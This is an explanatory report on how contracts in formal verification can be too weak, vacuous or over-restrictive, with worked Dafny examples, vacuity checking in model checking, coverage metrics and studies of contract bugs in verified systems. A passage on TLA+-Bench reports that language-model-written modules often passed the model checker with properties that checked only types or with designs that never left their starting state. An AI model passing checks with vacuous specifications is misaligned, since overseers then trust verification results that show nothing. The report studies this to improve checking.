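# Weak, vacuous and over-restrictive postconditions, and how their strength is measured

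## What a contract says and how it can be too weak or too strict

In formal verification, a contract is a precise description of what a program must do, written in logic so that a machine can check it. Its precondition is what must be true of the input before the program runs, and its postcondition is what must be true of the output, given the input, when the program ends. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its contract on every input the precondition permits, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

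However, a proof shows only that a program satisfies its contract. A verifier will accept a program with a serious bug if the contract doesn't rule the bug out, and it will reject a correct program if the contract rules out a correct answer. These errors matter more now that people accept AI-written code without reading it. Lahiri argued in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that this leaves formal specifications as the only check that scales.

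### A method, its contract and its proof

Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in. Its keyword for a precondition is `requires` and its keyword for a postcondition is `ensures`. Here is a Dafny method that returns the larger of the two numbers in a list `s`:

```
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| == 2
  ensures m >= s[0] && m >= s[1]
  ensures m == s[0] || m == s[1]
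{
  if s[0] >= s[1] { m := s[0]; } else { m := s[1]; }
}
```

The precondition restricts the method to lists of length two. Dafny joins the two `ensures` lines with "and", so the result `m` must be at least as large as both elements and be one of them.

A contract divides obligations between a method's caller and its writer. The caller must supply a list of two elements and may then rely on the postcondition. The writer may assume the list has two elements and must make the postcondition true however the method ends. Dafny tries to prove that both obligations are met. When it finds no proof, either the code and the contract disagree or the prover missed a proof that exists, and the official guide to Dafny warns that it can be difficult to tell which.

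When Dafny checks a caller, it uses only the contract of the called method and ignores the body. The guide illustrates this with a method `Abs`, meant to return the absolute value of `x`, whose only postcondition is `0 <= y`. A caller that computes `Abs(3)` cannot prove that the result is 3, even though the body returns 3. The guide then replaces the body with `y := 0`, and the method still verifies. A body that always returned 17 would verify too. To rule out every result except the absolute value, the guide adds two postconditions: `y` equals `x` when `x` is not negative, and `y` equals `-x` when `x` is negative.

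What a successful proof establishes can be put exactly. Write P(x) for the precondition, Q(x, y) for the postcondition, and M(x) for the output of the program on input x. The proof shows that

for every x, if P(x) then Q(x, M(x)).

Dafny also proves that the program has no runtime errors, such as an index beyond the end of an array, and that it terminates (except in specially marked loops). The formula doesn't refer to what the programmer wanted. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, and another expects [1, 3, 4], which drops the repeated number entirely. Even if a contract states one reading precisely and a program provably meets it, the program is wrong for a user who meant the other reading. A tool can't determine which reading was right without consulting the user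 or a substitute for the user, such as a set of worked examples.

### Contracts as sets of permitted pairs

A verifier treats a method as any program that meets its contract, so we can think of the contract as a set of input-output pairs. For a precondition P and postcondition Q, the pair (x, y) is in the set when P(x) implies Q(x, y). If x violates the precondition, the implication is true for every y, so the contract allows any output. A program meets the contract when all of its input-output pairs are in the set.

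One contract is stronger than another when it logically implies the other, meaning that the weaker contract permits every pair the stronger one permits. Any program that meets the stronger contract therefore also meets the weaker one. Adding a postcondition can only remove pairs, so it either strengthens the contract or leaves it unchanged. The University of Maryland's course notes *Getting Started with Dafny* do this for the minimum of two numbers, first requiring that the result be no larger than either number, then adding that it equals one of them. Many contracts are not comparable, because each permits pairs that the other excludes.

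Strengthening a precondition, by contrast, weakens the whole contract, because the program has fewer inputs to get right. Suppose P is replaced with a stronger condition P′, which fewer inputs satisfy. The new contract still permits every input-output pair that the old one permitted. If the input satisfies P′, it also satisfies P, so Q holds of the pair and the new contract permits it. If the input doesn't satisfy P′, the new contract permits any output.

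An exercise in the Dafny guide keeps the full contract for absolute value, changes the body to `y := x + 2`, and asks for a precondition under which the method verifies. The answer is `x == -1`, the only integer for which `x + 2` equals the absolute value. For the body `y := x + 1`, no integer works, so the method verifies only under a precondition that is never true. Both bodies are wrong as implementations of absolute value, but the postcondition is correct in both cases, even though that is where a reader would look for trouble.

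The error can also be much smaller. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of programs with contracts, discusses a function that removes the element at index k from an array. The right precondition is that k is less than the size of the array. Requiring k to be less than the size minus one excludes the last element, so a program could do anything when a user asks to delete it. If the precondition is "less than the size plus one", the program has to handle an index that does not exist.

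### The maximum of a two-element list, in full

We can count every pair of input and output in a small example. Suppose the list holds two numbers a and b, each 0, 1 or 2, and the output m is also 0, 1 or 2. There are nine lists and three possible outputs for each, so there are 27 pairs. In nine of them m is the maximum, and in the other 18 it is not.

A contract's acceptance rate is the share of right pairs it accepts, and its rejection rate is the share of wrong pairs it rejects. An ideal contract scores 100% on both.

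The postcondition `true` accepts all 27 pairs, so acceptance is 100% and rejection is 0%. An unsatisfiable precondition, such as "a is less than b and b is less than a", has the same effect with any postcondition, because the postcondition applies only to inputs that satisfy the precondition, and there are none. Both contracts are vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies them.

The postcondition "m is at least as large as every element" accepts all nine right pairs, but it also accepts five wrong ones: outputs 1 and 2 for the list (0, 0), and output 2 for the lists (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). It therefore rejects 13 of the 18 wrong pairs, or 72%. A program that always returns 2 satisfies it. A contract like this, which accepts at least one output that the intended behaviour forbids, is called weak.

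The postcondition "m equals an element that is strictly larger than the other" is too strict. On the six lists with unequal elements, it accepts only the maximum. On (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), neither element is strictly larger, so it accepts nothing. It therefore rejects all 18 wrong pairs but accepts only six of the nine right ones (67%). A contract is over-restrictive if it rejects at least one correct output, as this one does, or if its precondition excludes an input the program should handle.

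The exact contract, used in the Dafny method above, requires the result to be both at least as large as every element and equal to one of them. It accepts the nine correct pairs and no others.

| Contract | Right pairs accepted (of 9) | Wrong pairs accepted (of 18) | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate | Programs that meet it (of 19,683) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | 9 | 18 | 100% | 0% | 19,683 |
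| Unsatisfiable precondition | 9 | 18 | 100% | 0% | 19,683 |
| m at least as large as every element | 9 | 5 | 100% | 72% | 24 |
| Exact postcondition, precondition a ≠ b | 9 | 6 | 100% | 67% | 27 |
| m equal to a strictly larger element | 6 | 0 | 67% | 100% | 0 |
| m equal to the smaller element | 3 | 6 | 33% | 67% | 1 |
| Exact contract | 9 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The last column counts programs by what they compute. With nine inputs and three possible outputs for each, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 programs, and only one is right. The "at least as large" contract allows three outputs on (0, 0), two on each of the three lists whose maximum is 1, and one on each of the rest, so it accepts 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 programs, 23 of them wrong. It therefore rejects 99.9% of wrong programs, but 72% of wrong pairs. Both figures are correct, but a rejection rate depends heavily on which wrong things one counts,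 so it means little without that information.

The strictly-larger contract accepts two thirds of the right pairs, yet no program can meet it, because every program has to return something on a tie. People usually discover this kind of mistake because the proof of a correct program fails and somebody looks for the reason. With a weak contract the proof succeeds, so nothing prompts anyone to look. The easiest way to repair the failed proof is to add the precondition that a and b differ, but this creates new problems. The correct program now verifies, but so do programs that return nonsense on ties, and 27 programs pass where none did before. The new contract is weak for the writer of the program and over-restrictive for its callers, who may no longer ask for the maximum of (1, 1). Its acceptance rate is 100% despite the harm to callers, because all pairs on excluded inputs count as accepted.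 One therefore has to check the precondition separately, against inputs that the program ought to handle.

The contract "m equal to the smaller element" permits exactly one output for each input, but that output is wrong whenever the elements differ. It is as precise as the exact contract but describes a different function. So precision alone, which one can establish without knowing the intended behavior, cannot show that a contract is right.

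### Why the strongest contract is not always the best

Strong contracts can expose bugs that weaker ones miss. In *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012) studied EiffelBase, a library of data structures that programmers had used for more than 20 years. One of its routines, `merge_right`, inserts a second list into a linked list just after a movable cursor. The standard postcondition was that the final length equals the sum of the two original lengths and that the cursor keeps its position. When the cursor stood before the first element, the routine inserted the second list one place too late. Merging "un" into "fold" gave "funold" instead of "unfold". The contract could not expose the bug, because both words have six letters and the cursor had not moved. Polikarpova and colleagues wrote a postcondition that defines the whole resulting sequence, and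 automatic testing against it found the error. Across their experiments, the stronger contracts exposed twice as many bugs but raised the ratio of specification to code from 0.2 to 0.46.

A stronger contract is not always better. The strongest possible contract permits no pairs, so no program meets it. Many tasks also have several right answers. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, gives the example of finding the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], both [4, 5] and [5, 4] are correct, so a contract that allows only one order rejects a correct program. Some contracts are loose on purpose. The University of Maryland notes include a method that returns some index from 0 up to but not including n, and they leave the choice of index to the implementer. The implementer can return 0 or n/2, and can later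 switch from one to the other without breaking any caller. Polikarpova and colleagues advocate strong contracts, but their method does not require a contract to fix a single result. They treat fixing one as a safeguard against accidentally leaving out an important property.

A contract can also be strong only because somebody copied it from the code. If the postcondition is "the output equals whatever this code computes", the contract permits one output per input, but the proof is trivial and any bug in the code is also in the contract. There is a mild form of this in the Dafny guide, which notes that the postconditions of `Abs` closely mirror its body. In a later exercise, the body and the postcondition both use the same function `abs`. To guard against this in their benchmark, Ye and colleagues wrote reference contracts that nobody could use directly as an implementation. When a model writes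 both the code and the contract, they require the proof to be against the reference contract, since the model could otherwise write the same thing for both and prove that they match.

A contract that looks like a program avoids this fault if it is an independent account of the task. For example, the guide also defines the Fibonacci numbers by the usual recursive rule, which is far too slow to run on large inputs, and recommends proving that a fast program agrees with it. A reader can check the definition by eye but not the fast program, so the proof is informative.

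### Mutants

Outside toy examples, nobody can list all the wrong programs, so researchers create some. A mutant is a deliberately altered copy of a program or an output, and a contract kills a mutant by rejecting it. For programs, this means in practice that the verifier fails to prove that the altered copy satisfies the contract. A mutant that survives may point to a gap in the contract. For example, if the first branch of `Max` is changed to return `s[0] + 1`, the mutant survives the "at least as large" contract, but the exact contract kills it.

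Changing the test `s[0] >= s[1]` to `s[0] > s[1]` never changes the output, because the two versions take different branches only on a tie, when both elements are the same number. This is an equivalent mutant, and no correct contract can kill it. Equivalent mutants are a persistent problem for the method, because a mutant that survives may be equivalent or may reveal a weak contract. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, examined 284 surviving mutants of Dafny programs by hand. They found that 157 were equivalent to the original and 77 revealed weaknesses, and they could not decide the other 50. One of the weaknesses was in a program for the shared-elements task. With the block that adds elements deleted, the program always returned an empty list but still verified, because the contract only required that everything in the result be in both arrays.

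### Words that change meaning between papers

Papers on contract quality use some terms in contradictory ways, most of all "sound" and "complete". For Lahiri, a contract is sound, or correct, if it holds on every correct input-output pair in a test suite, and its completeness is the share of corrupted outputs that it rejects. Ye and colleagues reverse the terms, calling a contract sound if only correct programs satisfy it and complete if all correct programs do. So "m is at least as large as every element" is sound and incomplete in Lahiri's terms, but complete and unsound in theirs. Logicians apply the same words to verifiers, where a sound verifier proves only true statements and a complete one can prove every true statement. Lahiri's paper also contains this sense.

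Papers also differ in how they use "strong" and "vacuous". *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines a strong contract as one whose precondition some input satisfies and which permits exactly one output for each such input. It calls a contract weak if it permits more than one output for some input, even when that freedom is deliberate, as in the Maryland index method. It uses "vacuous" only for preconditions that are never true, whereas Lahiri's example of a vacuous contract is `ensures true`. It calls a contract "infeasible" if it permits no output for some input, as the strictly-larger contract does on ties.

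| Word | Who uses it | Meaning there | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Lahiri | Holds on every correct pair tested | Acceptance rate of 100% |
| Sound | Ye and colleagues | Only correct programs satisfy it | Rejection rate of 100% |
| Complete | Lahiri | Share of corrupted outputs it rejects | Rejection rate |
| Complete | Ye and colleagues | All correct programs satisfy it | Acceptance rate of 100% |
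| Complete | Polikarpova and colleagues | The final state is a function of the initial state | Single-output |
| Strong | Polikarpova and colleagues | Attempts to capture the entire behaviour | No single equivalent |
| Strong | Silva and colleagues | Exactly one output for each permitted input | Single-output |
| Vacuous | Lahiri | Postcondition always true | Vacuous |
| Vacuous | Silva and colleagues | Precondition never true | Vacuous |

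From here on, this report uses "acceptance rate" and "rejection rate" instead of "soundness", "correctness" and "completeness", however a paper assigns those terms. One contract is "stronger" than another if it implies the other, which is then "weaker". A contract is "weak" if it allows an output that the intended behaviour forbids, so a deliberately loose contract is not necessarily weak. A "single-output" contract permits exactly one output for each permitted input, though that output may be wrong. "Vacuous" describes a postcondition that is always true or a precondition that is never true.

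## Vacuity checking in model checking

In the 1990s, hardware engineers began to use model checking on real chip designs and ran into properties that held for the wrong reason. A model checker takes a property and a finite description of a design, and decides whether the property holds in every possible run of the design. The description is a graph in which each node is a state that fixes the value of every signal, and arrows lead to the states that can come next. The property is a formula in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with operators for time. The checker covers every reachable state, so its answer is exact for that graph. When the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a run that breaks it. When the property holds, most checkers return only that answer, as Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003) point out in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*.

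The standard example is "every request is eventually acknowledged":

G(request → F ack)

Here G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step". A design in which no request ever occurs satisfies this formula, because the left side of the implication is false at every step. Beatty and Bryant described the problem in 1994 and called it antecedent failure.

Antecedent failure resembles the unsatisfiable precondition in the previous section, but a vacuous contract holds of every program, while the request formula fails in many designs and is vacuous only in some. Vacuity in model checking is therefore a relation between a formula and a design. The cause may be a badly written formula, a fault in the design, or a problem in the environment, the engineers' model of the circuitry that sends the requests.

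### Changing the formula

At first engineers guarded against antecedent failure by hand, writing an extra formula to check that a request could occur. Armoni and colleagues described this as still the usual industrial practice in 2003. By then Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, had published an automatic method, first in 1997 and then in a 2001 journal version. They called a formula vacuous in a design if the design satisfies it and some part of it could be replaced with anything else without making the design violate it.

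There are infinitely many things one could write there, but the checker only has to try one of them. Which one depends on the part's polarity. A part is positive if it stands under an even number of negations and negative if it stands under an odd number. The left side of an implication counts as one negation, because "p → q" means "not p, or q". Making a positive part harder to satisfy can only make the whole formula harder to satisfy, and nothing is harder to satisfy than `false`. So if the formula survives `false` in that position, it survives everything. Writing M for the design, φ for the formula and ψ for a positive part of it:

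if M satisfies φ with ψ replaced by `false`, then M satisfies φ with ψ replaced by any formula at all.

For a negative part the same reasoning applies with `true`.

To test the "F ack" part of the request formula, which is positive, the checker replaces it with `false`. The result is G(request → false), which means that no request ever occurs. If the design still satisfies this, the original pass was vacuous. If not, the checker returns a counterexample, a run containing a request. Since the original formula holds in every run, that request is acknowledged. Engineers call such a run an interesting witness and can inspect it to see how the design satisfies the property.

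Because `request` has negative polarity, the checker replaces it with `true`, which gives `G F ack`, meaning that acknowledgements keep coming forever. If the design satisfies that formula, the original property holds regardless of requests. Testing `ack` separately from `F ack` adds nothing, because `F false` is equivalent to `false`.

Four small designs show the possible results. Except in the second, requests may come at any time or not at all.

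| Design | Original formula | "F ack" replaced by `false` | "request" replaced by `true` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges each request one step later and is otherwise silent | Holds | Fails | Fails | Not vacuous |
| Receives no requests and sends no acknowledgements | Holds | Holds | Fails | Vacuous in "F ack" |
| Acknowledgement line permanently on | Holds | Fails | Holds | Vacuous in "request" |
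| Like the first, but sends one stray acknowledgement at power-up | Holds | Fails | Fails | Not vacuous |

Beer and colleagues reported that, in their experience at IBM, typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the environment. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, and Armoni and colleagues both quote this statement. It gives no count of designs or formulas, so the 20% is best taken as an experienced team's estimate. The figure also covers only first runs, when mistakes are most common.

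The word "always" is more doubtful. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David (who also co-wrote the IBM paper), Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem. In the third design in the table, for example, if the receiver is always ready, its designers may have tied the acknowledgement line on deliberately. Requests then make no difference, as the checker reports, but nobody needs to fix anything. *Vacuity in practice* adds that checking for vacuity is slow under some definitions, so an engineer can wait a long time for a warning of no interest. It concentrates on a narrower fault, temporal antecedent failure, in which the condition that should trigger a property never fully occurs.

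### Formulas that mention the same thing twice

The 1997 method handled only a restricted class of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi (1999, with a journal version in 2003) extended it to CTL\*, which includes the two most widely used temporal logics, LTL and CTL. LTL describes runs one at a time, while CTL can also describe the different futures possible from a given state. They also gave a general way to build the altered formulas and use them to produce the interesting witnesses. A full check takes about one extra model-checking run for each part of the formula.

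Their method tests only one occurrence of a part at a time, so a formula with no content can pass the vacuity check. Consider G(p → p), which is true of every design whatever p means. Replacing the left p with `true` gives "p holds at every step", and replacing the right p with `false` gives "p never holds". In a design where p is sometimes true and sometimes false, both altered formulas fail, so the method reports that both occurrences matter.

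Armoni and colleagues, some of them at Intel, met this problem in ForSpec, a property language with operators such as exclusive "or" that give a part both positive and negative polarity. They replaced every occurrence of the part with the same new signal, x, whose value can change freely at each step. If the formula holds however x behaves, the part is irrelevant. G(x → x) always holds, so this test catches the empty formula. For a part of mixed polarity, the checker adds x to the design as one extra variable and runs as usual, so the test takes about as much computation as ordinary model checking.

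Armoni and colleagues called this trace vacuity, and they also preferred it because adding an unrelated signal to the design does not change the result. In a design with a single state, where p is true, the property "if p is true now, it is true at the next step" holds whatever formula replaces p, because any formula about p has the same value at every step. p therefore appears to be irrelevant. If the design gains an unrelated signal q that can switch on and off, replacing p with q makes the property fail, so p appears to matter, although nothing about p has changed. Under trace vacuity p matters in both designs, because the free signal x that replaces p can be true now and false at the next step.

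Gurfinkel and Chechik found that trace vacuity has a similar weakness once a formula can compare alternative futures. Their example is the property that, in every state, the next value of p is the same on all branches. A design with one state that loops back to itself can also be described with that state split into two identical copies, either of which can come next. No temporal formula can distinguish the two descriptions. With a single state, any signal substituted for p has the same next value on all branches, so p looks irrelevant. With two copies, the substituted signal can be true in one and false in the other, so p matters.

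They therefore count a part as irrelevant only if it is irrelevant in every description with the same behaviour, and call this bisimulation vacuity. Testing for it takes exponential time for CTL and doubly exponential time for CTL\* in the worst case. For a formula that only makes claims about all futures, though, checking whether a successful result is vacuous is no harder than model checking.

All these definitions agree with the original one when a part occurs only once, so they give the same verdicts on the request formula and on many other properties of the form "if this, then eventually that". The later work matters most for formulas that repeat a signal, where the simple test can miss a tautology.

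### Vacuous passes in TLA+-Bench

Vacuity is also a problem when a language model writes both the design and its properties. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) gave language models an English description and asked for a module in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems. They then ran TLC, the model checker for TLA+, with a configuration file from an existing human-written module. The file sets the constants and names the properties to check, but the language model's module defines those properties. A language model could therefore pass by defining the required property as `TRUE`.

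The main experiment used 100 tasks and three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-pro and Claude Opus 4.5), producing 300 modules. TLC passed 30 of them, or 10.0%. The most common fault was a module whose names did not match the configuration, and most failures were unrelated to vacuity. When Bisharat and colleagues supplied the names and prompted the models again, the pass rate rose to 18.7%.

They then screened the 30 passes, counting a module as substantive only if it reached more than one state and its property was neither a syntactic tautology nor a mere statement about types (for instance, that a counter is always a whole number). Twelve passes met this standard, which is 4.0% of the 300 modules, so the plain pass rate was two and a half times the substantive rate. Of the other 18, nine never left their starting state, although the corresponding human-written modules all did, and nine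 checked only types. None used an obvious tautology as its property.

The human-written material had similar gaps. In 112 of the benchmark's 403 modules with a configuration, the configuration names no property, so a pass shows only that the module runs. For the main experiment, Bisharat and colleagues started with 146 modules that describe systems and removed 46 because they had a single reachable state and any model would pass them.

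A final test gave a much lower figure, 1.7%, but it is hard to interpret. Bisharat and colleagues replaced each checked invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state, with `TRUE` and ran TLC again. They counted a pass as meaningful if the altered run failed, which happened in five of the 18 cases where the test applied. The other 12 passes checked only temporal properties and counted as not meaningful by default. An invariant is a positive part, so `TRUE` is the easiest possible replacement, and a module that satisfied the original invariant should satisfy `TRUE` as well. The five failures must have had some other cause, perhaps that those modules also used the invariant's definition elsewhere, for example to restrict their starting states. Replacing the whole invariant with `FALSE` would not help either, because every module with a reachable state would then fail. An informative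 test would replace parts of the invariant, as Beer and colleagues did with formulas. The 4.0% figure is therefore more useful, though it still includes any module with an active design and a weak property about its behaviour.

### Changing the design

The last design in the table above sends a stray acknowledgement but gets the same verdicts as the correct one. No replacement inside the request formula can reveal this, because the formula does not restrict when acknowledgements may occur. Coverage in model checking looks for such gaps by keeping the formula fixed and changing the design, which produces mutants in the sense of the previous section. If the formula still holds after a change, it does not constrain that aspect of the design.

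Hoskote and colleagues proposed a coverage measure in 1999, and Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi developed it in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2001). To compute it, a tool flips a chosen output signal in one state and checks the property again. If the property now fails, it covers that state.

For example, suppose a design starts in an idle state, with its request and acknowledgement signals both off. It can stay idle or move to a waiting state, where the request is on. From there it moves to a done state, where the request is off and the acknowledgement is on, and then returns to idle. We can flip the acknowledgement in each state in turn.

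| State in which the acknowledgement flips | Request formula alone | Request formula plus a ban on stray acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|
| Idle (off becomes on) | Still holds | Fails |
| Waiting (off becomes on) | Still holds | Fails |
| Done (on becomes off) | Fails | Fails |

The request formula covers one of the three states. It permits an acknowledgement while the design is idle or in the same step as the request, because F includes the present step. The added property bans an acknowledgement at the first step and, after that, allows one only if the previous step had a request. Together the two properties cover all three states and also exclude the design with the stray acknowledgement.

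The simplest way to measure coverage is to run the checker once for every state and signal, which is far too slow for a large design. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi gave algorithms that avoid many of these runs. They also distinguished between flipping a signal on every visit to a state and flipping it on a single visit, since a property may fail under one change and still hold under the other.

In *Have I Written Enough Properties?*, Katz, Grumberg and Geist (1999) built the most permissive design that satisfies the formula and compared it with the real design, instead of altering the real design. The formula may be too loose wherever it permits a state or transition that the real design lacks. If there are no such states or transitions, the formula describes the design completely. Requiring a complete description is too strict if the engineer left a choice open on purpose.

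Full coverage does not guarantee strong properties either. The two properties in the example also hold for a design that receives requests on two successive steps and acknowledges only the second. Each request has an acknowledgement somewhere after it, and the acknowledgement comes directly after a request. No single flip in the three-state design produces this behaviour, because that design never receives two requests in a row. Coverage measures whether small changes to one design make a property fail, and a wrong design can differ from it in larger ways.

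### Proving `false` in a program

Program verifiers have their own version of the test for antecedent failure. If a method's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, including `false`. One can therefore ask the verifier to prove `false` and treat success as a warning. Dafny accepts this method:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  requires a < b && b < a
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
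{
  m := 0;
  assert false;
}
```

If the verifier can prove `assert false` on the first line of a method's body, the precondition or some background assumption is contradictory. If it can prove it only at the end, the cause lies between those two points. The programmer may have added a false assumption, or the method may call another one whose postcondition is impossible and whose body nobody has verified. A method that deliberately runs forever gives the same result, because no execution reaches its end.

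Several tools automate this. Boogie, the verifier that Dafny relies on, has a `/smoke` option that inserts `assert false` at various points in a program and reports the ones it can prove. Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, has a similar option, `-wp-smoke-tests`, which looks for contradictory preconditions and unreachable code. Dafny's `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` option warns when a proof rests on contradictory assumptions. Silva and colleagues also use the "prove `false`" probe in DafnyCert. As with hardware, some warnings are harmless. A proof by contradiction is meant to reach a contradiction, and Dafny lets the programmer mark such assertions to silence the warning.

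These tests are less conclusive than vacuity checks in model checking. A model checker can determine whether a property of a finite design holds vacuously, but a program verifier may fail to find a contradiction that exists. Suppose a precondition requires positive integers x, y and z with x³ + y³ = z³. No such integers exist, so the contract is vacuous, but an automatic prover is unlikely to prove this because it is a case of Fermat's last theorem. A failed attempt to prove `false` is therefore only weak evidence that the precondition is satisfiable. Finding an input that meets the precondition proves that it is.

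The probe also can't detect the other kind of vacuous contract. If the precondition is satisfiable and the postcondition is `true`, `false` can't be derived from them. Detecting this kind requires a different probe, which replaces the method's body with `m := *`, Dafny's notation for assigning an arbitrary value to `m`. If the method still verifies, every output meets the postcondition.

The previous section's contracts for the maximum of two numbers show how little the two probes together cover. The last column counts how many of the 19,682 wrong programs meet each contract.

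| Contract | Can the verifier prove `false`? | Does an arbitrary output verify? | Wrong programs that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable precondition | Yes | Yes | 19,682 |
| `true` | No | Yes | 19,682 |
| m at least as large as every element | No | No | 23 |
| Exact postcondition, precondition a ≠ b | No | No | 26 |
| m equal to the smaller element | No | No | 1 |
| Exact contract | No | No | 0 |

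The probes catch the two vacuous contracts but report no problem with the other four, only one of which is correct. Beer's replacement test also misses the flaw in "m is at least as large as every element". Replacing either half of that postcondition with `false` makes the proof of the correct program fail, so both halves affect the result. The contract lacks the requirement that m be one of the elements, and a test that only alters the written contract cannot detect a missing requirement.

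## Verified software whose contracts let bugs through

Experts leave requirements out of contracts too, even in systems with long and correct proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems, all research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each run copies of one program on several servers, so clients still get answers when a server fails. Chapar is a database that stores values under keys across several servers.

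Such a proof relies on parts that nobody has proved: the contract, the verification tools and the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, listed assumptions that might be false, and tested them. Their test software duplicated network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors from the operating system. They also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the other two.

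"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in shim layers, three in verification tools and two in contracts. The shim bugs caused the most visible harm, and nine of them could crash or hang a server. Verdi's server, for example, crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces, because the unverified shim assumed that a single read would return all of it. One of the tool bugs made IronFleet's build system report success whenever the prover crashed, even for a program that asserted `false`.

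The search lasted more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems have more features and far more users. Still, the result suggests that the proofs worked for the properties they covered.

### The IronFleet duplicate-request fault

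IronFleet's contract covers a whole system rather than a single method. It describes an imaginary single server, and the proof shows that the real servers together do only what that server could have done. The aim is linearizability, which means clients see results as if one server had carried out their requests one at a time.

IronFleet's contract didn't require its servers to ignore repeated requests, although they did. Suppose a client asks the servers to add one to a counter. The servers may receive the request twice, either because the network delivers it twice or because the client gets no reply and sends it again, since it can't tell whether the request or only the reply got lost. The counter should still rise by only one. Libraries of this kind usually number each client's requests so that the servers can recognise and ignore repeats.

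Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer removed duplicates. The altered program still verified, even though its servers could add two to the counter for a single request, so it is a mutant that the contract failed to kill. Without altering the program, they also combined its contract with that of a counter application that comes with IronFleet, and Dafny proved from the two contracts that a single operation could leave the counter in any state.

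The developers agreed that the contract doesn't cover duplicates, but they didn't accept that this was a bug, because in their understanding linearizability doesn't require each request to take effect exactly once. They said they had known about the omission and that the application running on the servers could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code explaining what the contract leaves out, but the verifier will still accept a version that counts requests twice. Fonseca and colleagues count the omission as a bug because applications generally expect such a library to deal with duplicates. Whether the contract is weak therefore depends on what the library was supposed to do.

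The other contract bug was in an example client for Chapar, which the developers verified with a model checker. One client stores a photo and then a post announcing it. Another client reads the post and, if the text is "Uploaded", reads the photo. The program should then check that the photo isn't empty, but it checked the post instead, which is never empty inside that branch. The check could never fail, so passing it gave no evidence that Chapar delivers the photo before the post.

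### Altering the contract instead of the program

Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. On three IronFleet functions that they chose for it, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to reproduce the effect of their patch. DafnyCert, by Silva and colleagues, has since automated the search for a second program that verifies. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests the contract itself, mostly without changing the program, using two automatic tools and a method for writing tests by hand.

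The simplest tool is a sanity checker of about 300 lines that reads a contract without running the verifier. It raises a serious warning if the postcondition doesn't mention the input or places no restriction on the output, and a milder one if it covers only part of either. For example, beginners often write a contract for sorting that requires only that the output be in ascending order. A method that always returns an empty list satisfies this contract. The checker raises the serious warning because the postcondition never mentions the input. The fix is to also require that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

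A tester can go further by writing small proofs about particular inputs and outputs, which Goldweber and colleagues call spec-testing proofs. They resemble unit tests, but they test the contract and need no program. For the faulty sorting contract, the tester might try to prove that it rejects the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500], because the 1 is missing. Dafny fails to prove this, which could mean that the claim is false or only that the proof needs more detail. The tester therefore asks Dafny to prove the opposite, that the contract accepts this output. That proof succeeds, which confirms that the contract is too weak. To look for an over-restrictive contract, the tester tries to prove that the contract accepts a correct output.

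If the program already has a proof, IronSpec can also alter the contract automatically. It makes one small change at a time, such as replacing ≥ with > or "and" with "or", and looks for a stronger contract that the program still meets. It discards any altered postcondition that follows from the original, because the program is certain to meet it, and then any that makes the contract vacuous. It reruns the whole proof with each remaining version. If the proof still succeeds, the program does something more specific than the contract requires, and a person has to decide whether the contract was meant to allow other behavior. For preconditions, IronSpec looks for a weaker one under which the proof still succeeds, which can expose a precondition that excludes too many inputs.

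For example, suppose someone writing a contract for the maximum of a and b mistakenly types "or" instead of "and", giving the postcondition `m >= a || m >= b`. It accepts 1 as the maximum of 0 and 2. Changing `||` to `&&` makes the postcondition stronger, and this change survives because the correct program still meets it. Changing the first `>=` to `>` survives too, but the `&&` version implies it, and IronSpec shows the tester only the strongest survivors. The tester then looks at the outputs that the original allows and the `&&` version forbids. Each of these is at least as large as one of a and b but smaller than the other, so it can't be the maximum.

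The repaired postcondition, `m >= a && m >= b`, is the weak "at least as large" contract from the earlier sections. IronSpec's small changes can't add the missing clause, but a small proof about the output 2 for inputs 0 and 1 would reveal the gap if the tester thought to try it.

Altering contracts has a practical advantage over altering programs, because contracts are usually shorter and a prover can compare the logical strength of two of them. This comparison lets IronSpec discard many uninformative changes automatically, whereas Amaral and colleagues had to sort surviving program mutants by hand. But IronSpec's method needs a finished proof, and it may find nothing if the program and the contract contain the same mistake.

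### Ten bugs in six systems

Goldweber and colleagues tested six open-source systems verified in Dafny and found at least one contract bug in each. The developers confirmed all ten.

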